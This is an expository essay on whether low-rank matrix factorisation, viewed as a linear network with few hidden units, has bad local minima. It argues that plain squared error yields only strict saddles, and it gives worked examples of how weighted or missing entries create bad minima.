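# Bad local minima in low-rank matrix factorisation when hidden units are few

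## Matrix factorisation as a linear network with few hidden units

Matrix factorisation approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two thin tables. Suppose a film service keeps its users' ratings in a matrix A with m rows, one per user, and n columns, one per film. We want a matrix U with m rows and k columns, and a matrix V with n rows and k columns, whose product UVᵀ is close to A (the ᵀ swaps rows and columns). *Weighted Low-Rank Approximations* (Srebro and Jaakkola, 2003) gives the standard interpretation, in which a small number k of factors shapes people's preferences. Each column of V is a pattern of preference across the films, and each row of U records how strongly each pattern applies to one user. For 10,000 users, 1,000 films and k = 10, U and V together hold 110,000 numbers, compared with ten million in A.

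The usual measure of fit is the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the table A and those of the product UVᵀ. Gradient descent starts from some U and V, often random, and takes many small steps in the direction that reduces this error fastest. Because each step depends only on the slope at the current point, the method can in principle stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest one. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, wrote that such minima are plentiful when k is what limits the model. Whether they were right depends on what exactly k limits and on what counts as a separate local minimum.

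### The network and its rank

A neural network with one hidden layer turns an input vector x into an output vector y in two steps. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and, in most networks, bends the result with a nonlinear function. Each output is then a weighted sum of the hidden units. A linear network leaves out the bending. With n inputs, k hidden units and m outputs, the hidden layer computes h = Vᵀx and the output layer computes Uh, so

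y = UVᵀx.

Column a of V holds the weights into hidden unit a, and column a of U holds the weights out of it, so the number of factors k is also the number of hidden units.

The training problems also match. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, train such a network on pairs (x, y) by minimising the sum of ‖y − UVᵀx‖². If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, so that the sum of xxᵀ over the data is the identity matrix, multiplying out the square gives ‖A − UVᵀ‖² plus a constant, where A is the sum of yxᵀ. If the inputs are correlated but still span the whole input space, Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) show in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* that an invertible change of variables brings the problem back to the same form.

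What the hidden layer restricts is rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are linearly independent: the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one, because its second column is twice its first. Written out by hidden unit, the product is

UVᵀ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_k v_kᵀ,

where u_a and v_a are the columns of U and V. Each unit contributes a matrix of rank at most one, so the sum has rank at most k. Conversely, every m×n matrix of rank k or less splits into k such terms. A linear network with k hidden units can thus express all the linear maps of rank up to k and no others, which is why Neyshabur and colleagues could say that limiting the units "exactly corresponds" to constraining the rank.

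The singular value decomposition can be used to find the smallest error possible under the rank restriction. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces σᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ, where the pᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the qᵢ, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 measure the size of each piece. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-k approximation under squared error keeps the k largest pieces and drops the rest. For example, the best rank-one approximation of the 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere keeps the 3, with an error of 1² = 1. Keeping the 1 instead gives an error of 3² = 9. A network with one hidden unit that settled on the smaller piece would therefore have nine times the minimum error. Whether training could settle there depends on the shape of the loss around that solution.

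There is some reason to expect bad local minima when k is below full rank. A convex loss has none on a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its members. But the network can represent only matrices of rank at most k, and these form a curved set with corners, which is not convex. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their midpoint, half the identity matrix, has rank two. Writing the matrix as a product of factors also makes the problem non-convex, even when the rank limit excludes no matrices.

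### Minima, saddles and second-order points

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and a critical point is a point where all these slopes are zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure curvature, and a negative eigenvalue means the loss bends downwards along some direction.

A point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. A local minimum is bad if its loss is higher than the loss at a global minimum. For example, the function 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32 has a bad local minimum at x = −1, where its value is 27, and a global minimum at x = 2, where its value is 0. Gradient descent with small steps converges to x = −1 if it starts slightly to the left of zero.

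For a saddle, the smallest possible linear network will do. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights v and u, and the target is 1:

f(u, v) = (1 − uv)².

The loss (1 − uv)² has partial derivatives −2v(1 − uv) and −2u(1 − uv) with respect to u and v. Both are zero at the origin and wherever uv = 1. The loss is zero on the curve uv = 1, so every point on it is a global minimum. At the origin the loss is 1, and the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −2 off it, so its eigenvalues are −2 and 2. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, a critical point with at least one direction of negative curvature. As t moves away from zero, the loss falls along the line u = v = t, where it equals (1 − t²)², and rises along u = −v = t, where it equals (1 + t²)².

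Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, analyse training on the same example for an arbitrary positive target, in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights converge to the origin only if they start exactly on the line u = −v, and from every other start they reach the curve of global minima. The loss is still not convex, since it is higher at the origin than at the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the origin lies midway between them. The rank limit excludes nothing here because every 1×1 matrix has rank at most one, so multiplying the two weights together is enough to produce the saddle.

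A second-order point is a critical point with no direction of negative curvature. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018) uses the same definition. Every local minimum is a second-order point, but the converse can fail when some curvature is zero. For example, x⁴ and x³ both have zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, which is the global minimum of x⁴ but not even a local minimum of x³. Wendin and Altafini also use a fourth power to show that second derivatives alone may not classify a critical point. Several algorithms come with guarantees that they escape strict saddles, which are critical points with a direction of negative curvature. If every second-order point of a loss is a global minimum, then all its other critical points are strict saddles, and such an algorithm can stop only at a global minimum.

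The literature often calls a bad local minimum "spurious", as *The Global Optimization Geometry of Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) does. Trager and colleagues instead use the word for a critical point that arises only from the way the weights produce the linear map. The origin in the example is spurious in their sense, but it is not a minimum. As a function of the product w = uv, the loss (1 − w)² has slope −2 at w = 0, so w = 0 is not a critical point of that function. The weights u = 1, v = 0 produce the same map as the origin, but the gradient there is not zero.

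### Why minima come in families

The global minima of (1 − uv)² form a curve because doubling u and halving v leaves the product alone. With k hidden units the same freedom is much larger. For any invertible k×k matrix R, replace U by UR and V by VR⁻ᵀ, the transposed inverse. Then

(UR)(VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = URR⁻¹Vᵀ = UVᵀ.

Multiplying the first factor on the right by an invertible matrix, and the second on the left by its inverse, leaves their product unchanged. The network therefore computes the same function, with the same loss on any data, and Chi and colleagues note that no measurement of the matrix can distinguish the two pairs of factors. Special cases include swapping two hidden units, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a nonzero constant while dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant.

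This freedom has dimension k², the number of entries in R. The factors have k(m + n) entries, while the set of matrices of rank at most k has dimension k(m + n − k), so the difference is k². In the film example, where k = 10, there are 110,000 weights and the set has dimension 109,900, a difference of 100.

If (U, V) is a local minimum then so is (UR, VR⁻ᵀ), because the substitution is a smooth, reversible map of the weight space that preserves the loss. So no minimum other than the origin can be isolated. *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2016) traces the infinitely many saddles and equivalent minima of the factorised loss to such symmetries. The Hessian at a minimum also has zero eigenvalues in the directions along this family of minima. In the small example, its determinant is zero along the curve uv =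 1.

The set of factorisations of a given product can be disconnected. Trager and colleagues prove that when the product has rank k and the hidden layer is narrower than both input and output, this set has exactly two connected components. They are separate because an R with positive determinant cannot change continuously into one with negative determinant without passing through a matrix that has no inverse. The curve uv = 1 likewise has two separate branches. If the product has rank below k, the set is connected, like the solutions of uv = 0, which form two axes that meet at the origin.

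A single bad solution gives infinitely many bad minima, in two separate valleys, because infinitely many weight settings have the same product UVᵀ. It therefore makes sense to count products rather than weight settings, and to treat minima with the same product as one solution. A claim that bad minima are numerous has to mean that they have many different products.

### The 2014 claim

Neyshabur and colleagues came to linear networks through an experiment on nonlinear ones. They trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits. With 32 hidden units, the network already fitted the training images without error, yet its error on new images kept falling as they added units. If the number of units controlled the model's complexity, adding units should have made it overfit. They suspected that the overall size of the weights controlled it instead, and turned to matrix factorisation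 as a case they understood better.

There they compared two ways of keeping UVᵀ simple. One caps k. The other leaves k large and limits the norm of the factors, roughly the sum of their squared weights. Citing Burer and Choi (2006), they wrote that local search over the weights reaches a global minimum under the norm limit if there are enough units. When k is capped instead, they wrote, the "limiting factor is the number of hidden units, and local minima are abundant".

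Neyshabur and colleagues gave no proof or experiment of their own for that last statement. They cited Srebro and Jaakkola's 2003 paper, which reports bad local minima when each entry's squared error has its own weight, but none for plain squared error. They did not say which loss they had in mind. Earlier they had called the low-rank restriction intractable "with most loss functions", but they did not repeat that qualification for local minima, so their statement reads as if it applies to every linear network with a narrow hidden layer.

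"Few hidden units" is also ambiguous. It can mean that k is below min(m, n), so the hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output (a bottleneck) and the network cannot represent every linear map. Trager and colleagues call a network "filling" if k is at least min(m, n). Or it can mean that k is below the true rank r*, the rank of the matrix that generated the data, if there is such a matrix. Zhu and colleagues use the terms under-, exact and over-parameterisation for k below, equal to or above the rank of the matrix they want to factorise.

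An experiment by Srebro and Jaakkola illustrates the difference. They generated 1000×30 matrices of rank three and added noise. Two hidden units are too few in both senses. Ten are more than enough for the underlying matrix but still form a bottleneck, which disappears only at k = 30. The noisy matrix will almost certainly have the full rank of 30, so three hidden units are exactly enough for the underlying matrix but far too few to fit the noisy data exactly. The 2014 sentence is about capping the rank and involves no true rank, so it fits the bottleneck sense. The true rank matters when asking whether training can recover a hidden matrix from partial measurements.

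The claim contains four statements, and they can be true or false separately.

1. Bad local minima exist in linear networks with few hidden units. A single example would establish this, though only for the loss function in the example.
2. The rank limit causes them. This could mean that they never occur without the limit, or, much more strongly, that the limit by itself is enough to produce them.
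3. They are abundant. Even when counted by product, this might mean that one problem has many of them or that many problems have at least one.
4. Lifting the limit removes them. The comparison that Neyshabur and colleagues drew changes two things at once, since their alternative has more hidden units and also a limit on the weights. Either change might be the one that matters.

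## Plain squared error: no bad local minima at any rank

Under plain squared error, every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, for every matrix A and every k. For example, a network with one hidden unit that fits diag(3, 1) by keeping the 1 and dropping the 3 is at a saddle, where the gradient is zero but training can still reduce the error. The proof finds all the critical points, then finds a way to reduce the error from each one that is not a global minimum. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that linear networks with one hidden layer have no bad local minima. Neyshabur and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such minima are abundant, citing a 2003 paper in which Srebro and Jaakkola gave their own argument that there are none.

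### Where the gradient is zero

Write P = UVᵀ for the product and E = A − P for the residual, the part of A that the network fails to fit. The gradient of ‖A − UVᵀ‖² is −2EV with respect to U and −2EᵀU with respect to V, so at a critical point

EV = 0 and EᵀU = 0.

Multiplying the first equation on the right by Uᵀ and the second by Vᵀ gives EPᵀ = 0 and EᵀP = 0. Every row of the residual is therefore perpendicular to every row of the product, and the same holds for their columns.

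Take the singular value decompositions of P and E separately, each as a sum of pieces σpqᵀ. The vectors p lie in the space spanned by the matrix's columns, and the vectors q in the space spanned by its rows. Because the columns of P are perpendicular to those of E, and the rows of P to those of E, all the vectors p from the two decompositions are perpendicular to one another, and so are all the vectors q. The pieces together therefore form a singular value decomposition of P + E, which is A. So at any critical point, P consists of some of A's singular pieces, each at its full size, and E consists of the rest.

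Trager and colleagues argue this way. Srebro and Jaakkola reach the same conclusion by solving the first equation for U, giving U = AV(VᵀV)⁻¹, and substituting this into the second. If V has perpendicular columns of length one and U has perpendicular columns, the columns of V must be eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are the vectors qᵢ in A's singular value decomposition.

The squared error at a critical point is the sum of σᵢ² over the omitted pieces, so among critical points it is smallest when the network keeps the k largest pieces. A best approximation of rank at most k exists because the set of such matrices is closed, and its factors must form a critical point. Keeping the k largest pieces therefore gives a best approximation, which proves the Eckart–Young theorem.

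### A way down from every other critical point

Suppose the product has rank k but does not keep the k largest pieces. Then it keeps some piece σᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ and omits a larger one, σⱼpⱼqⱼᵀ. Replacing the kept piece by the omitted one would lower the error, but a local minimum is about small changes, so the replacement has to be gradual. Averaging the two pieces will not do, because their average has rank two and would need an extra hidden unit. Trager and colleagues instead rotate one piece into the other. For an angle α between 0° and 90°, let

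p(α) = cos α · pᵢ + sin α · pⱼ,
q(α) = cos α · qᵢ + sin α · qⱼ,
s(α) = cos²α · σᵢ + sin²α · σⱼ,

and put s(α)p(α)q(α)ᵀ in place of the kept piece. This matrix has rank one at every angle, so k hidden units suffice along the whole path.

The error along the path is easy to compute. Let B be the sum of the two pieces. For unit vectors p and q, ‖B − s·pqᵀ‖² equals ‖B‖² − 2s·pᵀBq + s², and here pᵀBq is exactly s(α). The two pieces therefore contribute

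σᵢ² + σⱼ² − s(α)²

to the error. As α grows, s(α) rises steadily from σᵢ to σⱼ, so this contribution falls steadily from σⱼ² to σᵢ². In the case of diag(3, 1), the error is 10 − s², which is 9 at the start, 6 halfway and 1 at the end.

For small α the contribution is about σⱼ² − 2σᵢ(σⱼ − σᵢ)α². The coefficient of α² is negative, so the error has negative curvature along the path and the critical point is a strict saddle. The result holds for every factorisation of the same product, because an invertible matrix R maps one factorisation, and the path through it, to another.

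The loss bends more sharply when the gap between the two singular values is larger. If U and V split the size of each kept piece equally, with √σᵢ·pᵢ in one and √σᵢ·qᵢ in the other, the Hessian's eigenvalue in this direction is −2(σⱼ − σᵢ). For singular values of 3 and 1 that is −4, and for 3 and 2.99 it is −0.02. When the values are nearly equal, the saddle is almost flat and training can stay near it for a long time, but it is still not a minimum.

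The remaining critical points are those whose product has rank below k. At these points the network has a spare hidden unit. In the simplest case, all the weights into and out of this unit are zero. For any omitted piece σpqᵀ, setting the unit's outgoing weights to εp and its incoming weights to εq, for some small number ε, adds ε²pqᵀ to the product. The piece's contribution to the error then falls from σ² to (σ − ε²)², or about σ² − 2σε², so the error again has negative curvature. A spare unit can also have nonzero weights on one side. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*, cite an earlier theorem that every critical point whose product has rank below k is a strict saddle unless it is a global minimum.

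The argument holds for any matrix A. If two singular values are equal, A has more than one singular value decomposition and may have several best approximations. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix has a continuous family of best rank-one approximations, including diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). Each has an error of 1 and is a global minimum.

Zhu, Soudry and colleagues also collect the known guarantees for training on losses of this kind. Gradient descent from a random start converges to a global minimum with probability one, and a version that adds noise to each step converges to one with high probability from any start.

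### How many saddles there are

Let d be the smaller of m and n. If the d singular values of A are positive and distinct, the singular value decomposition is unique apart from signs, so each choice of k pieces gives exactly one critical product of rank k. Trager and colleagues conclude that there are C(d, k) such products, the number of ways to choose k pieces from d, and that only one is a minimum.

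They also count the independent directions of negative curvature at each one, called the index. There is one such direction for each way to swap a kept piece for a larger omitted one. If the pieces are numbered from largest to smallest, the index is also the sum of the kept numbers minus k(k + 1)/2, the sum of the numbers from 1 to k. Srebro and Jaakkola's printed formula subtracts k(k − 1)/2 instead. This must be a slip, because it would give the global minimum k directions of descent.

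The matrix diag(3, 2, 1) with one hidden unit has C(3, 1) = 3 critical products of rank one:

| Product UVᵀ | Squared error | Directions of negative curvature | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 0, 0) | 2² + 1² = 5 | 0 | global minimum |
| diag(0, 2, 0) | 3² + 1² = 10 | 1 | strict saddle |
| diag(0, 0, 1) | 3² + 2² = 13 | 2 | strict saddle |

The path from diag(0, 2, 0) to the global minimum passes through a matrix with 1.25 in each of the four top-left entries and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank one and an error of 7.75, between 10 at the start and 5 at the end. From diag(0, 0, 1), one path leads to the minimum and another to diag(0, 2, 0), which has a lower error but is also a saddle. At the only other critical point, all weights are zero and the error is 14. The Hessian there has three negative eigenvalues, −6, −4 and −2, one for each piece the network could start to learn.

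In this example, saddles with lower error have fewer ways down. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi (1989) describes this as a general feature of linear networks and warns that it could make the later saddles harder to escape. The index formula supports the warning for any sequence of improving swaps, since each swap lowers the sum of the kept entries' positions, counted from the largest. The pattern does not hold between arbitrary saddles. For diag(10, 4, 3, 2, 1) with two hidden units, keeping the 10 and the 1 gives an error of 29 and three directions of descent, while keeping the 4 and the 3 gives an error of 105 and only two.

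The number of saddles is large at realistic sizes. Srebro and Jaakkola's noisy 1000×30 matrices each have 4,060 critical products of rank three, of which 4,059 are saddles. The example with 10,000 users, 1,000 films and k = 10 has about 2.6 × 10²³ critical products of rank ten, but only one is a minimum.

### Training on inputs and outputs

When a network learns from pairs of inputs and outputs, the inputs form the columns of a matrix X and the desired outputs form the columns of Y. With W = UVᵀ, the loss is ‖WX − Y‖². Trager and colleagues use a change of variables to reduce the case of correlated inputs to the plain problem.

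Let S = (XXᵀ)^½ be the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is XXᵀ. It exists and has an inverse as long as the inputs span the whole input space. Multiplying out the loss, and writing ⟨F, G⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of F and G, gives

‖WX − Y‖² = ‖WS‖² − 2⟨WS, YXᵀS⁻¹⟩ + ‖Y‖².

Completing the square turns this into ‖WS − A‖² plus a constant, where A = YXᵀS⁻¹. Since WS = U(SV)ᵀ, a network with weights U and V has the same loss on the original data, up to the constant, as a factorisation of A with factors U and SV.

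Statisticians call this change of variables whitening. Because V ↦ SV is linear and invertible, it takes local minima to local minima and strict saddles to strict saddles. Correlated inputs can therefore stretch the loss surface but cannot add a bad minimum. For two inputs of equal scale with a correlation of 0.99, S stretches one direction about 14 times as much as the other, so gradient descent may be slow. If the inputs do not span the whole space, the weights along the missing directions have no effect on the loss, and the problem reduces to a plain one with fewer inputs.

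Baldi and Hornik worked with the regression problem from the start. They wanted to explain why, in many simulations, training by gradient descent did not seem to suffer from local minima, at a time when no mathematical result supported that impression. They found that a critical map of rank k first makes the ordinary least-squares prediction, with no limit on rank, and then projects it onto k eigenvectors of

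Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ.

This matrix is AAᵀ for the whitened target A, so its eigenvectors are the vectors pᵢ in A's singular value decomposition. The global minimum uses the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues. If the network must reproduce its inputs (Y = X), then Σ = XXᵀ and the global minimum corresponds to principal component analysis, which keeps the k directions in which the data vary most.

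Their theorem assumes as many outputs as inputs, a hidden layer no wider than either, an invertible XXᵀ, and a full-rank Σ with distinct eigenvalues. They considered the conditions on the data mild, since random data satisfy them with probability one, and treated equal eigenvalues in an appendix. They proved that the remaining critical points are saddles but did not examine the curvature there, and noted that gradient descent could in theory get stuck at one. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues later proved that, for one hidden layer of any width, there are no bad local minima and every saddle is strict, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction. They assumed only that the inputs span the input space.

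### More than one hidden layer

A deeper linear network multiplies three or more matrices. It can express only maps whose rank is at most the width of its narrowest layer, so adding layers at least that wide does not change which maps it can express. Baldi and Hornik stated, without proof, that the main features of the loss surface remain the same with several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for any number of layers of any widths, showing that every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle.

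Kawaguchi assumes that there are no more outputs than inputs, that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, and that the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues object that the condition on XYᵀ is more restrictive than it looks. If a map whose rank is below the number of outputs generated those outputs without noise, then XYᵀ does not have full rank and the theorem does not apply, yet this is exactly the case in which a narrow hidden layer could fit the data perfectly. Noise in the outputs normally restores full rank.

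Trager and colleagues avoid the condition. They show that, at any depth, the squared error has a bad local minimum in the weights only if it has one on the set of matrices of rank at most k, where k is now the width of the narrowest layer. The rotation of singular pieces rules out a bad local minimum on that set. The only requirement on the data is that the inputs span the input space. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, also take it as established that deep linear networks have no bad minima under squared error, even with a bottleneck.

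Depth does add a new kind of saddle. The smallest example has one input, one output and two hidden layers of one unit each, with weights u, v and w and a target of 1:

f(u, v, w) = (1 − uvw)².

At the origin, the gradient and every entry of the Hessian are zero, because the lowest-order term that involves the weights is −2uvw. The origin is therefore a second-order point. It is not a local minimum, since along u = v = w = t the loss is (1 − t³)², which falls as t increases from zero. But the loss falls very slowly. At t = 0.1 it is 0.998, compared with 0.980 for the corresponding step in the network with two weights. More generally, Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning deep linear neural networks* that, unless XYᵀ is zero, the point with all weights equal to zero is a saddle, which is strict with two weight matrices but not with three or more.

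Kawaguchi had already shown that such saddles exist whenever there are at least two hidden layers. He also showed that a saddle has a direction of negative curvature if the product of all the weight matrices except the first and last has rank equal to the smallest hidden width. With one hidden layer there are no matrices in between, so every saddle is strict. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, and finds that only a fraction of the critical points that correspond to rank-limited solutions are non-strict saddles.

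An algorithm that uses only slopes and curvature is therefore no longer guaranteed to reach a global minimum from every starting point in deep linear networks. But the obstacle is a saddle, and it comes from the number of layers. The rank limit isn't the cause, because the network with weights u, v and w can express every linear map from one input to one output.

### What this means for the 2014 claim

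A hidden layer narrower than the input and output makes the set of linear maps the network can represent non-convex, but plain squared error still has no bad local minima at any width. A rank limit alone therefore does not create them. If Neyshabur and colleagues meant their sentence to include plain squared error, it is wrong for that loss.

A tighter limit on hidden units does not produce more saddles either, at least when counted by product. With three hidden units, a 1000×30 matrix with distinct positive singular values has 4,526 critical products of rank three or less. With 30 units, enough to express every map, it has 2³⁰, or more than a billion, because every subset of the 30 pieces then gives a critical product. In both cases, all but one of these products are saddles.

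The proof depends on the choice of loss. Under plain squared error, the slope with respect to each entry of the product is proportional to the residual in that entry, so a zero gradient makes the residual perpendicular to the product. If the loss weights some entries more than others, the equations contain a weighted residual instead, and the critical products may no longer be made up of A's singular pieces.

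## How weights, missing entries and other losses create bad local minima

A 2×2 matrix and one hidden unit are enough to produce a bad local minimum if errors in some entries count more than errors in others. Weighted approximation minimises

J(U, V) = Σ Wᵢⱼ(Aᵢⱼ − (UVᵀ)ᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all entries and each entry has its own weight Wᵢⱼ, which is zero or positive. Srebro and Jaakkola give several reasons for using unequal entry weights. In gene-expression data, for example, separate noise estimates may exist for each measurement, and noisier entries should count less. An entry weight of zero means that the entry is missing, like the rating of a film that a user has not seen.

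### Where the proof for plain squared error fails

Write P = UVᵀ for the product and E = A − P for the residual, as before. With entry weights, the equations for a critical point become

(W∘E)V = 0 and (W∘E)ᵀU = 0,

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The matrix perpendicular to P is now W∘E instead of E, so the proof no longer forces P to consist of A's singular pieces.

Srebro and Jaakkola trace the problem to the step that solves for U. If V is fixed, the best choice for row i of U is

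uᵢ = (VᵀWᵢV)⁻¹VᵀWᵢaᵢ,

where aᵢ is row i of A, written as a column, and Wᵢ is the diagonal matrix of that row's entry weights. If all entry weights are one, every row uses the same inverse, (VᵀV)⁻¹. Replacing V by VR for a suitable R turns VᵀV into the identity for all rows at once, and this leads to the eigenvector equation for AᵀA. With unequal entry weights, each row has its own matrix VᵀWᵢV. A suitable R can turn any one of them into the identity, but in general no R makes all of them diagonal together. With one hidden unit they are single numbers, so they are already diagonal, but rescaling V still cannot set them all to one.

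Unweighted approximations can be built up one component at a time, because the best rank-three approximation is the best rank-two approximation plus one more singular component. Srebro and Jaakkola note that when entries have unequal weights, the best solution for k hidden units may not be part of any best solution for k + 1.

An important exception is when the matrix of entry weights has rank one, so that Wᵢⱼ = sᵢtⱼ with positive row weights sᵢ and column weights tⱼ. VᵀWᵢV is then the same matrix for every row, apart from the factor sᵢ. Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, write out the reduction to the plain problem. Multiplying Aᵢⱼ by √(sᵢtⱼ), row i of U by √sᵢ and row j of V by √tⱼ turns the weighted error into a plain squared error. This rescaling is linear and invertible, so it preserves local minima, and the weighted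 problem, like the plain one, has no bad local minima at any k.

The same rescaling works when a linear network learns from pairs of inputs and outputs, so weighting some outputs or some training examples more than others does not create bad local minima. Bad local minima become possible when the relative weights of the examples differ from one output to another, for instance because some examples lack some of the outputs.

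### A bad local minimum in a 2×2 matrix

Srebro and Jaakkola's example approximates the matrix A with rows (1, 1.1) and (1, −1) using one hidden unit. The two diagonal entries have weight 1 + α and the other two have weight 1. When α > 0, this weight matrix has rank two, so the exception does not apply.

Only the direction of V matters, because U can absorb its length and sign. Setting V = (cos θ, sin θ) for angles θ between 0° and 180° therefore covers every case. Let J*(θ) be the error after choosing the best U for that angle. For a row with entries a and b and entry weights p and q, the best U leaves an error of

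pq(a sin θ − b cos θ)² / (p cos²θ + q sin²θ).

Adding the two rows gives

J*(θ) = (1 + α)[(sin θ − 1.1 cos θ)² / (1 + α cos²θ) + (sin θ + cos θ)² / (1 + α sin²θ)].

A local minimum of J* is also a local minimum of J, since J(U, V) is never below J*(V).

With equal entry weights (α = 0), both denominators are one and the formula simplifies to

J*(θ) = 2.105 + 0.105 cos 2θ − 0.1 sin 2θ.

This is a single wave with a minimum of 1.96 at 68.2° and a maximum of 2.25 at 158.2°. The singular values of A are 1.5 and 1.4, so the minimum is the error 1.4² from dropping the smaller singular component, and the maximum is the error 1.5² from dropping the larger one. The maximum of J* is a saddle point of J.

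For small α, the extra weight on the diagonal adds approximately α(1 + 0.525 sin 4θ) to J*. This term has minima at 67.5° and 157.5°, one close to the existing minimum of J* and the other almost exactly at the saddle. Once α exceeds about 0.07, the term's upward curvature near the saddle outweighs the saddle's downward curvature, and the saddle becomes a local minimum. A 7% difference in entry weights is enough because the singular values are nearly equal, which makes the saddle almost flat.

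At α = 1, where the diagonal entries count double, both minima are easy to see:

| α | θ | Error | First row of UVᵀ | Second row of UVᵀ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2° | 1.96 | 0.52, 1.29 | −0.21, −0.52 | global minimum |
| 0 | 158.2° | 2.25 | 0.48, −0.19 | 1.21, −0.48 | strict saddle |
| 1 | 64.2° | 2.27 | 0.68, 1.41 | −0.33, −0.68 | global minimum |
| 1 | 154.0° | 2.61 | 0.65, −0.32 | 1.34, −0.65 | bad local minimum |

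The signs of the entries explain why there are two minima. In a rank-one matrix, the product of the diagonal entries equals the product of the other two. In A these products are −1 and 1.1, so a rank-one matrix without zeros must have at least one sign wrong. The diagonal entries have heavier weights, so both minima have the correct signs there and the wrong sign for either the 1 in the lower left or the 1.1 in the upper right. The loss is smaller when the sign of the 1 is wrong, so this is the global minimum.

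Moving from the bad minimum to the other solution in small steps raises the error from 2.61 to at least 3. An entry has to change sign along the way, so the path must pass through a matrix where that entry is zero. An entry uᵢvⱼ of a rank-one matrix is zero only if uᵢ or vⱼ is zero, and then its whole row or column is zero. Every row and column of A contains one diagonal entry and one other entry. When the product is zero at both, the diagonal entry adds at least 2 to the error and the other adds at least 1.

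This example shows that weighted squared error can have bad local minima when there are few hidden units. It may also explain the wording of the 2014 claim. Immediately after the example, Srebro and Jaakkola refer to "the abundance of local minima", although they do not count them and add that gradient methods usually avoided them. In an earlier version of the work, *Generalized Low-Rank Approximations*, they say that J* has far more saddles than local minima.

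How unequal the entry weights must be to create bad local minima depends on the target. In *The Non-convex Geometry of Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, Li, Zhu and Tang (2016) use the same pattern of entry weights, 1 + a on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, but their target is the 2×2 matrix of ones, which has rank one, so one hidden unit can fit it exactly. They require the two factors to be equal, and find that bad local minima appear only when a exceeds 2, so that the largest entry weight is more than three times the smallest. Calculating J* for this target gives the same threshold when the factors can differ. At a = 3, the fitted matrix at the bad minimum has 0.6 on the diagonal and −0.6 elsewhere, with an error of 6.4.

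Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Global Optimality in Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, prove that there are no bad local minima if the largest entry weight is at most 1.5 times the smallest. Their theorem requires the target to have rank at most k, the number of hidden units, and the loss to include a penalty that keeps the two factors balanced. Srebro and Jaakkola's example has a bad minimum at a ratio of 1.07, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the matrix has rank two and the network has one hidden unit.

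### Missing entries

When entries are missing, the observed entries have weight one and the missing entries have weight zero. Training can stop at the wrong matrix even when the observed entries uniquely determine the full matrix. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) constructs examples of this, and a version of the smallest one fits in a 3×3 matrix.

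Let the true matrix be zzᵀ with z = (1, ε, 1), where ε is a small positive number:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | ε | missing |
| Row 2 | ε | ε² | ε |
| Row 3 | missing | ε | 1 |

Only one rank-one matrix agrees with all the observed entries, and both of its missing entries are 1. The model is xxᵀ, a network with one hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are equal. Its loss is

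f(x) = (x₁² − 1)² + (x₂² − ε²)² + (x₃² − 1)² + 2(x₁x₂ − ε)² + 2(x₂x₃ − ε)².

At x = (1, 0, −1), the first and third terms are zero, the second is ε⁴, and the last two are 2ε² each. The loss is therefore 4ε² + ε⁴. The slope with respect to x₂ is −4ε from entry (1, 2) and +4ε from entry (2, 3), which cancel, and the other two slopes are zero. The Hessian is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8 | −4ε | 0 |
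| x₂ | −4ε | 8 − 4ε² | −4ε |
| x₃ | 0 | −4ε | 8 |

Eliminating x₁ and x₃ leaves a curvature of 8 − 4ε² − 4ε² = 8(1 − ε²) for x₂. So all the eigenvalues are positive when ε is between 0 and 1, and (1, 0, −1) is a bad local minimum. At ε = 0.1 its loss is only 0.0401, but it predicts −1 for the missing entries, whose true value is 1.

The bad minimum arises because the data only weakly determine the sign of the third entry. At ε = 0, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) both fit the data exactly. A small nonzero ε makes the first one correct but leaves a local minimum near the second. Yalcin and colleagues use longer chains of this kind to get exponentially many bad minima.

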